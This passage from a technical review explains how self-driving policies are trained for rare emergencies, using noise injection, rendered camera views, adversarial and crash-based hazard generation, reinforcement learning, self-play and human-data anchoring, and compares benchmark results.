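The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained policy will make. But nobody knows those mistakes until the policy has been trained, so DART estimates them in rounds. After some demonstrations, it trains a provisional policy and compares it with the expert:

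$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t e_t^{\top}, \qquad e_t = \hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the difference between the two actions in situation $x_t$, and the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ gives the size of the errors in each control and how they vary together. If a driving policy made most of its errors in steering, DART would mostly disturb the steering. DART then scales the noise to the total error the developers expect from the finished policy and collects more demonstrations.

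Laskey and colleagues prove that this noise reduces one measure of the distance between the expert's drives and the policy's, but the distance could still be very large. Without noise, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation gives zero probability to any other action, so the distance to an imperfect policy is infinite. Any noise that makes every action possible reduces it to a finite number.

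The experiments are more convincing. Four people taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 49% |
| DART, noise at 3 times the measured error | 79% |
| DART, noise at 6 times the measured error | 72% |

The stronger noise may have been too much for the people to correct well. In simulation, DART performed as well as DAgger on four robots. On the most complex one, a humanoid, the expert's performance fell by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies DAgger had to run scored 80% below the expert. This would be an important advantage for a car, because the expert stays in control and the mistakes stay small.

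In the same simulations, adding equal noise to every control performed poorly and led to unsafe behavior, so Laskey and colleagues concluded that the noise level has to be optimized. But in 2025, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* found that simple noise did about as well as DART and DAgger in its simulations, and was more reliable on the humanoid.

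The two results probably differ because of the amount of noise. The DART experiments used a standard deviation of 1 for every control in the simple version. In one of the 2025 experiments, a disturbance of about 0.4 per control already counted as large, since the controls ranged from −1 to 1. The later method also has two further rules:

- Record what the expert intended, not the disturbed command that the robot carried out. With strong noise, imitating the disturbed commands was disastrous, while imitating the intended ones improved performance.
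- Mix disturbed demonstrations with undisturbed ones. With disturbed runs alone, the learner may never find out exactly what the expert does on the normal path, and in some problems an error remains no matter how much data it gets.

With a half-and-half mix, the 2025 theory guarantees that

$$E_{\text{drive}} \lesssim \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\, E_{\text{data}}$$

where $E_{\text{drive}}$ is the squared deviation from the expert over a whole run, $E_{\text{data}}$ is the squared prediction error on the mixed demonstrations, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants that don't depend on $T$ or $\sigma$. The error is at most proportional to the length of the run, instead of growing exponentially. Larger noise improves the guarantee, up to a limit that depends on how smoothly the expert and the robot respond to changes.

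The smoothness condition is reasonable for lane keeping, where a slightly larger drift calls for slightly more steering. It is much less reasonable for a pedestrian at the curb, whose next step can change the right action from no braking to full braking. The experiments also used simulated robots, not cars. On a public road, developers could disturb the steering only slightly, and they could hardly add noise to the brakes while a driver was trying to avoid a collision.

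### New camera views from displaced positions

Many recent policies plan directly from camera images, so they cannot use ChauffeurNet's redrawn maps. *SimScale* (Tian, Li et al., 2025) instead makes realistic camera images from displaced positions. It reconstructs each recorded scene as a cloud of soft, colored 3D blobs, a method called Gaussian splatting, and then renders the view from the new position. Unlike NVIDIA's flat-ground approximation, this accounts for the shape of cars and buildings.

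Each example covers two four-second periods. In the first, the car leaves the human's path and follows one of 16,384 candidate paths. It can end up as much as 2 meters to the side of the human's position and 20 meters ahead or behind, with a heading up to 20 degrees different. In the second period, a program supplies the path that the policy should learn. Tian and colleagues compared two programs. One looks for a recorded human maneuver that leads back to where the human driver ended up. The other is a rule-based planner that knows the exact position of everything in the scene and need not return to the human's path.

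They trained several planners on about 100,000 real scenes, both alone and with up to 237,000 simulated scenes added, and tested them on navhard, a difficult benchmark. Its score, out of 100, multiplies the results for collisions and other rule violations by an average for progress, comfort and similar qualities.

| Planner | Real data only | Plus returns to the human's path | Plus rule-based planner's paths |
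|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, predicts one path | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive, can predict several | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, scores a fixed list of paths | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense with a larger image network | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

GTRS-Dense did slightly better still, with 46.9 and 48.0, when the simulated scenes included scores for its candidate paths but no path to imitate. On navtest, a broader benchmark of real scenes, the best versions of the planners gained 0.8 to 2.9 points.

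Part of the improvement on navhard may come from familiarity with artificial images. The benchmark's first stage has 244 real scenes, and its second has 4,164 scenes rendered by Gaussian splatting, the same technique that produced the training images. The best versions gained 5.6 to 7.6 points in the rendered stage but only 0.8 to 5.3 in the real one. Since they all gained at least a little in the real stage, familiarity can't explain all of the improvement.

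The experiments also show several ways in which constructed examples can mislead a policy:

- Paths that always return to the human's route soon stop adding anything new. As more of them accumulate, flaws in the rendered images can outweigh the benefit, and performance may fall.
- When the same recorded scene leads to many different constructed paths, a planner that predicts only one tends to average them. LTF began to get worse once it had as many simulated scenes as real ones, while DiffusionDrive kept improving.
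- The rule-based planner drives less smoothly than a person. In navhard's rendered stage, one of DiffusionDrive's comfort scores fell from 72.8 to 31.9 after training on its paths.
- Poor reconstructions help less. In one comparison using equal amounts of data, the larger GTRS-Dense scored 44.5 with low-quality images and 46.1 with better ones.

SimScale also removes one of ChauffeurNet's limits by making the other vehicles react. A standard car-following formula controls them, so they slow down if the displaced car gets in their way. GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 with 120,000 of these scenes and 43.7 with 141,000 scenes in which traffic did not react. The larger version scored 46.7 and 45.6, respectively.

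A displacement of 20 meters is also large enough to create danger, such as a car much too close to the one in front. Tian and colleagues show examples of near-collisions that the policy has to avoid within a short distance. These still result mostly from the policy's own position. The car-following formula makes other drivers respond sensibly, so it won't make one of them run a red light. The movable objects in the reconstruction are all vehicles, so a pedestrian can't step out from between them.

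### Learning from paths that go wrong

All of these methods need a good path back from the displaced position. But if a planner proposes several paths and a separate network, the scorer, chooses among them, the scorer can learn from bad paths, as long as they are labeled as bad.

Li and colleagues point out that a competent planner provides few useful examples of this kind. Its proposals tend to be close together and mostly safe, so the scorer seldom has to distinguish a path that barely misses another car from one that barely hits it. They make such examples by bending the human's path, either sideways toward the edge of the road or forward along the same route toward the vehicle ahead. The sideways version of point $i$ is

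$$\tau_\delta[i] = \tau_h[i] + \delta\, w(s_i)\, n, \qquad w(s) = \bar s^{\,2}(3 - 2\bar s)$$

where $\tau_h[i]$ is the human's position, $\delta$ is the size of the displacement and $n$ is its direction. The distance along the path is $s$, and $\bar s$ is that distance divided by 10 meters, up to a maximum of 1. With a displacement of 1 meter, the path has moved 10 centimeters after 2 meters, 50 centimeters after 5 meters and the full meter after 10.

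In the forward version, the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead is half a meter in one example. In three others, the car overlaps that vehicle by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 meter. A simulator labels each result. Li and colleagues choose the displacements based on what the simulated car does, because its steering controller doesn't follow the drawn path exactly. For instance, a car following a path drawn 7 centimeters over the edge of the road might stay on the road.

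They added the examples to the training of scorers for two planners, without changing the planners themselves. The overall scores on navtest were:

| | Planner's own choice | Scorer trained on planner's paths | With random extra paths | With designed extra paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| MeanFuser | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 90.4 |

The designed paths added 0.4 and 0.3 points to the plain scorer's result, while the same number of random paths added little or nothing. (DiffusionDrive started from 84.2 on navtest in the SimScale experiments, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.) Progress and lane keeping got slightly worse with both planners, perhaps because the scorer became more cautious.

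MeanFuser's chosen path broke a safety rule in 3.35% of scenes, down from 3.70%, a drop of about 43 scenes out of 12,146. Almost all of this improvement came from staying on the road. The collision rate fell only from 1.70% to 1.65%, or about six scenes, which is no more than the variation between training runs. DiffusionDrive's collision score improved more clearly, from 98.39 to 98.56.

The forward displacement matters more for emergencies because it trains the scorer to recognize too little braking. But it requires a vehicle ahead in the recording. The scorer also can choose only from the paths the planner proposes, and even a perfect choice among DiffusionDrive's 20 paths would score 95.9. If a pedestrian steps out and none of those paths brakes hard enough, better scoring can't prevent the collision.

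## Simulated emergencies and learning from reward

Displacing the policy's own car adds no hazards, so developers who want to teach evasive maneuvers have to create them, usually in a simulator. The policy can then learn the right response from a program that has more information than it does, or from a reward.

### Making other cars cause a crash

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, start with an ordinary 20-second traffic scene in CARLA and alter the paths of the other vehicles until the policy crashes. They let the policy drive the scene, measure how close it came to a collision, adjust the other vehicles' steering and acceleration slightly, and run the scene again. The adjustments reduce this cost:

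$$\mathcal{C} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d(s_t^0, s_t^i) + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{other}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the policy's car (vehicle 0) and vehicle $i$ at step $t$. $\phi_{\text{other}}$ penalizes the other vehicles for getting too close to each other, $\phi_{\text{road}}$ penalizes them for approaching off-road areas, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Without these penalties, the easiest solution might be a pileup or a car that drives across the sidewalk.

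KING calculates each adjustment from the other vehicles' equations of motion without accounting for how the policy will respond, although the policy does respond when the scene runs again. With three minutes of computing per scene, KING found a collision in 82.5% of cases, compared with 68.3% for the best trial-and-error method.

Some of these crashes are useless as lessons because no driver could have avoided them. A rule-based expert, which knows where every vehicle is and predicts their movements accurately, therefore drives each scene too. With four other vehicles, it found no safe path in about 20% of scenes. The remaining crashes fell into six groups of fairly similar size, including cut-ins, head-on collisions and collisions with crossing traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues kept about 300 solvable scenes, set a fifth aside for testing, and used the expert's driving in the rest as new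 demonstrations. The table shows how often the policy collided after further training:

| Further training on | Held-out KING scenes | Hand-built intersection scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Dangerous scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

More practice at ordinary driving was enough for the policy to avoid many of the held-out crashes. But the other vehicles in those scenes follow fixed paths tailored to the original policy, so a policy that arrives a moment earlier or later may miss them by luck. The hand-built scenes are a better test because they weren't designed around the original policy, and only training on dangerous scenes improved results there.

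This remedy is still behavior cloning, but the hazards are simulated and a program demonstrates the driving. It can therefore have an imitation gap if the program brakes for a movement that the policy can't yet foresee. All the adversaries are vehicles, so the method leaves out pedestrians who step into the road.

### Hazards that resemble real crashes

A generator that only looks for collisions tends to produce drivers who seem to be aiming at the policy's car. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) use real crashes to make the hazards more believable. They selected about 144 avoidable crashes from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos and reconstructed the paths of 385 road users. They labeled 142 instances of braking and 86 of swerving as making the situation safer. In 83 instances, a road user made the situation worse by not reacting.

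A network first learns to group similar behavior from Waymo's public recordings and then adapts to the crashes. A prediction model generates 32 paths for another vehicle to create a hazard. The system keeps the six that come closest to the paths the policy's car took in earlier attempts, then picks the one that most resembles known unsafe behavior.

Stoler and colleagues added this selection step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL. To see how aggressive the hazards were, they replayed the human's original drive, which can't dodge anything. It succeeded in 18% of CAT's scenes and 32% of SEAL's. With the crash-based selection, it succeeded in 49% and 47%, so the hazards had become considerably milder. The researchers then trained policies by reinforcement learning against each kind of hazard and averaged the results over seven tests:

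| Hazards during training | Success | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT, crash-based selection | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL, crash-based selection | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Stoler and colleagues report that their selection step improved success by an average of 9.2% in relative terms. Nearly all of the gain came from policies staying on the road more often, since crash rates hardly changed. Training with the older generators had already reduced crashes substantially, but the resulting policies left the road more often, in some cases because they overreacted. Training on more realistic hazards seems to have made the policies' responses more measured.

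### An opponent that keeps learning

A fixed set of hazards becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore treats training as a game in which an attacker controls another vehicle and the policy defends itself. They take turns learning. The ideal attacker chooses path $Y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{attack}}(Y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

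where $P_{\text{traffic}}$ is how likely the path is in normal traffic, $J$ is the total reward that the policy earns when it meets that path, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the attacker favors the worst cases.

Suppose another car stays in its lane with probability 0.98, cuts in closely with probability 0.019 and swerves head-on into the policy's car with probability 0.001. The policy earns rewards of 10, 2 and 0 in these cases. With $\tau = 2$, the attacker stays in its lane 45% of the time, cuts in 48% and swerves head-on 7%. With $\tau = 0.25$, it swerves head-on in 99% of scenes, and the policy hardly practices anything else.

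The attacker lowers the same reward that the policy is trained to increase, so it can cause failures other than collisions, such as leaving the road. But its realism depends on the traffic model. If that model was trained on ordinary logs, its estimate of how often people swerve into oncoming traffic is based on very few examples.

### What a reward can teach

Once a simulation includes a hazard, a policy can learn to avoid it from rewards, without a demonstration. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps out, a collision earns −1, a safe stop earns 0, and the policy brakes in one attempt out of 100. Its average reward is −0.99. The braking attempt did 0.99 better than average, and each of the others did 0.01 worse. Researchers call this difference the advantage, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. After enough attempts, the policy brakes nearly every time, whereas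 a policy that cloned drivers who braked 1% of the time would keep braking at that rate.

The policy does have to try braking before training can reinforce it. A reward can also teach something useful in crashes that no driver could avoid, provided that the penalty depends on speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, penalize a collision at $v$ meters per second by

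$$C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

With $C = 1$, the penalty for hitting someone is 2 at 36 km/h and about 1.4 at 16 km/h, so braking is worthwhile even when it comes too late to prevent the collision. KING's filtering would discard such a scene.

Unlike the cloning loss, a reward function gives weight to harm, but it doesn't make emergencies more frequent. Training still aims to increase the policy's average reward over all the situations it meets, and few of those are dangerous unless developers add hazards.

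### Imitation with a penalty for collisions

An early large-scale test of reward on real driving data came from Waymo. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) introduced BC-SAC, which adds a cloning term to a standard reinforcement-learning method called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

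$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that a second network predicts for action $a$ in situation $s$. The other term is the logarithmic cloning objective on the human data $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The reward depends only on the distance to other vehicles and to the road edge, each with a one-meter margin so that the policy also avoids near contact. The policy learns everything else that makes driving look normal from the cloning term.

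The data covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco, which would include roughly 40 to 55 near-crashes at the 100-Car rate. The researchers split it into ten-second segments and ranked them with the difficulty model used by Bronstein and colleagues. All methods did best when trained on the hardest tenth. The table shows how often each policy then collided or left the road, with MGAIL, an imitation method that trains in closed loop, for comparison.

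| | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest half | All | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline result, a reduction of more than 38% in failures in the hardest scenarios, compares BC-SAC's failure rate of 2.59% with MGAIL's 4.21%. Relative to plain cloning, the reduction was 55%. Over all scenarios, however, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL. It also covered less distance, which may account for some of its safety, although a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety.

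*Imitation Is Not Enough* argues that demonstrations should guide the policy where data is plentiful and reward should guide it where data is scarce. The results fit this argument fairly well. BC-SAC's advantage over cloning grew with difficulty, from 23% on all scenarios to 35% on the harder half, 42% on the hardest tenth and 55% on the hardest hundredth. Training on only the hardest 1% of segments raised cloning's failure rate over all scenarios from 3.64% to 6.85%, but raised BC-SAC's only from 2.81% to 3.38%. However, difficulty is an imperfect substitute for rarity, since some hard situations are common.

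The improvement was also not mainly in emergency braking. Sideswipes and road departures made up 24 of 40 sampled MGAIL failures and 10 of 40 sampled BC-SAC failures. In 15 of the sampled BC-SAC failures, another vehicle hit the policy's car because that vehicle was replaying its recorded path and couldn't react.

In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls such replayed traffic insufficient. It says reinforcement learning requires closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles respond when the car swerves or brakes. It says this simulation also lets it test rare events, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes, before its cars encounter them. Waymo also uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to look for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles.

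### Driving among copies of itself

Self-play removes human drivers from training. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple in which one network controls up to 150 road users at once, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each earns reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for collisions, traffic violations and harsh movements.

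Each road user has random weights on these terms and cannot observe anyone else's. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic, so emergencies arise without being scripted.

A full GIGAFLOW training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the near-crash rate in the 100-Car study, that much human driving would include about 1.5 million near-crashes, compared with about 1,400 in the data for Alpamayo 1. The number in GIGAFLOW could be far higher or lower, because its simulated drivers are more reckless than humans in some ways and more skilled in others.

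Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that ordinary driving came to dominate the simulated data as the policy improved. The network could predict the outcome of such driving almost perfectly, so the advantages were close to zero and the network learned almost nothing from them. They therefore discard up to 80% of the samples, those with advantages closest to zero. This can raise the share of emergencies at most fivefold, but it also focuses training on moments when the choice of action matters.

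Charraut and colleagues released OpenGigaflow, an open version of GIGAFLOW, on December 3, 2026. They trained a network with 3.8 million weights for a trillion steps on simulated CARLA maps. In self-play, it drives about 680,000 kilometers between infractions (collisions or road departures), compared with more than 3 million for GIGAFLOW. They caution that self-play tests use familiar maps and opponents, so the results don't show how the policy would handle unfamiliar drivers.

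### A higher score than the human driver

A team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV also avoided human demonstrations when it built DriveZero, but it trained the system in scenes taken from real logs. A teacher policy, DriveRL, knows the positions of everything around it and practices in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right)$$

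Here $h_t$ is the penalty for a serious safety failure, which ends the drive and sets $d_t$ to 1. Reaching the goal earns $g_t$. The six scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. They are multiplied, so a zero in any one cancels the step's credit. A drive lasts 110 steps at five per second, so three seconds of very uncomfortable emergency braking would forfeit at most 15/110, or about 0.14.

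The trained teacher then plans a path from each logged frame, and a camera-based planner learns to reproduce it. This second stage is also imitation learning, with a program as the expert.

The Xiaomi team tested the teacher on three sets of scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from human driving logs. When other traffic replayed the log, the teacher scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5 out of 100, compared with 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0 for the human drives. When other vehicles could react, the teacher led by 14 to 20 points, but that comparison is unfair to the human, whose recorded path can't adjust when those vehicles behave differently than they did in the log.

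On NAVSIM, the best camera-based version of DriveZero scored 95.3 overall, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. Its advantage came from progress, where it scored 92.5 and the human scored 87.5. In the Xiaomi team's examples, the human hesitates or waits although the road is clear. The planner scored lower than the human on avoiding at-fault collisions, 99.2 to 100, because it caused collisions in scenes where the human caused none.

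Replacing human paths with the teacher's didn't help by itself. A smaller version of the planner scored 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the teacher also drove each scene toward different destinations, which isn't possible with recorded driving.

### What the scores leave out

The most widely reported nuPlan test, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. The table gives scores with reacting traffic. It includes two more systems trained by reinforcement learning. *TerraZero* (2026) uses self-play, and *CaRL* (2025) uses a simple reward and about a thousandth of GIGAFLOW's training data.

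| Planner | Source of behavior | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveRL | Reward | 94.3 |
| TerraZero | Reward, self-play | 94.2 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reward, self-play | 93.8 |
| CaRL | Reward | 93.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 |
| OpenGigaflow | Reward, self-play | 91.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 |
| Recorded human drive | Human | 80.3 |

The planners trained by reward do much better than the one trained by imitation, but a planner with hand-written rules does too, so a high score needn't mean skill in emergencies. The scenes total 4.7 hours, and at the 100-Car rate, a random sample of that length would have about an 8% chance of containing a near-crash. The reacting vehicles follow a formula that keeps them in their lanes at a safe distance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's scoring also penalizes hard braking as uncomfortable, strongly rewards progress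 and ignores red-light violations.

Of GIGAFLOW's 15 collisions in these scenes, nine resulted from faulty starting positions or sensor noise. In four, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car while it was stopped or already evading. In the other two, another vehicle ran a light. The policy wasn't to blame for those two, but a driver running a light is the kind of emergency that calls for an evasive maneuver.

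CARLA does include pedestrians who dart into the road, and these pedestrians and cyclists together caused 20% of GIGAFLOW's infractions there. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider this a limitation of the benchmark because the pedestrians don't react when the car tries to avoid them. The researchers think preventing these collisions would require drastic overfitting. That may be true of the closest cases, but in others, slowing down near the sidewalk might have been enough, as in the vegetation scene from *CoReVLA*.

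Charraut and colleagues built several emergencies to demonstrate their policy, including a darting pedestrian and a lead car that brakes hard. A video of one successful stop is encouraging, but a collision rate over thousands of varied stops would be much better evidence.

### Learning from paths marked as wrong

Negative examples require neither a good response nor practice in a simulator. In their November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues take the unsafe paths they found close to the human's and train the planner to stay away from them. They use up to 16 per scene, each between 0.3 and 1 meter from the human's path on average. The loss for one unsafe path is

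$$\max(0,\ 0.9\,a - d)$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the human's path and $d$ is its distance from the planner's. If $a$ is 0.8 meters and the planner's path is 0.5 meters from the unsafe one, the loss is 0.22. If the planner copies the human exactly, $d$ is also 0.8 and the loss is zero, so the new lesson never conflicts with perfect imitation. The network also learns to judge whether a given path suits the scene.

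Sampling the planner itself didn't produce enough bad paths, because eight paths sampled for the same scene differed by only 2 centimeters on average. A planner that can represent several maneuvers may therefore produce only one in practice, and that maneuver may not be braking.

With negative examples, the planner scored 40.4 on the difficult navhard benchmark, 4.1% better than the strongest comparable model. On ordinary NAVSIM scenes it scored 93.3, compared with 92.9. In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, it scored 30.6, compared with 27.2 for a similar model without negative examples. The HUGSIM result is more informative because the researchers picked the bad paths with the same kind of evaluation that produces the NAVSIM scores.

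These examples can teach a planner that braking slightly less hard would have caused a collision with the car ahead, but only if a car was braking there in the recording, because the examples add no new hazards.

### Rewards and simulators that teach the wrong lesson

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a self-play system like GIGAFLOW for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. The team used smaller networks and much less simulated driving, but they also traced several failures to the reward. It penalized crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lanes entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. The policy also ignored many stop signs, because the reward gave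 it no incentive to stop unless another vehicle was coming.

In an emergency stop, the policies could brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is below the 0.5 g that the 100-Car analysts used as a guideline for near-crashes. They needed 12.5 meters to stop from 36 km/h, twice the distance in the earlier pedestrian example. Braking above 3 m/s² also carried a penalty of up to 0.01 per tenth of a second, or 0.25 for the whole stop, while the penalty for a collision at that speed was up to 2. Counting just these two penalties, full braking increases the expected reward only if the chance of a collision is above 12.5%. A careful driver would surely brake hard for a pedestrian at a much lower risk.

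DriveZero's teacher has a similar physical limit, and a policy can't learn from reward to brake harder than its simulator allows. The teacher's deceleration can increase by at most 8 m/s² each second, so it needs about 10.5 meters to stop from 36 km/h even if nothing else restricts its brakes.

Simulated traffic can also leave out hazards. Pedestrians in DriveZero's training worlds follow their recorded paths, as do pedestrians and cyclists in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), so the policy encounters few who step out suddenly unless they did so in the recording. The Xiaomi team's simulator also adds road users who first appear partway through a log only if the policy's car is within 5 meters of the human driver's recorded position. This prevents cars from appearing in impossible places but removes some surprises. *CaRL* warns more generally that an approximate simulator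 may pose an easier problem than the one it represents.

Training on reward can produce driving that other people don't expect. In Waymo's 2022 experiments, the policy trained on reward alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. An unexpected swerve can itself be dangerous if the driver in the next lane is relying on the car to stay in its lane.

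### What human driving still contributes

A small amount of imitation may be enough to correct this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave their policies a very simple reward: 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then cloned a separate policy from a small set of human drives and penalized the main policy for departing from it:

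$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The last term measures how differently the two policies distribute probability over possible actions, averaged over the situations that the main policy reaches. All policies trained by self-play had about 63 years of simulated driving. Cornelisse and colleagues tested them among vehicles that replayed human drives:

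| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Training with 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, though the policy left the road more often. At the 100-Car rate, half an hour of driving has less than a 1% chance of containing a near-crash, so the policy almost certainly didn't learn to handle emergencies from the human data. It probably learned conventions that prevent many conflicts, such as waiting for others to pass instead of squeezing through a narrow gap. In an emergency, the anchor might favor the wrong action, because a policy cloned from 30 quiet minutes would assign a high probability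 to driving on as normal. The collision penalty would then have to outweigh the anchor.

The simulations also depend on human driving. RCG's generator selects from paths produced by a model of human traffic, and DriveZero's simulated worlds start from recorded scenes.
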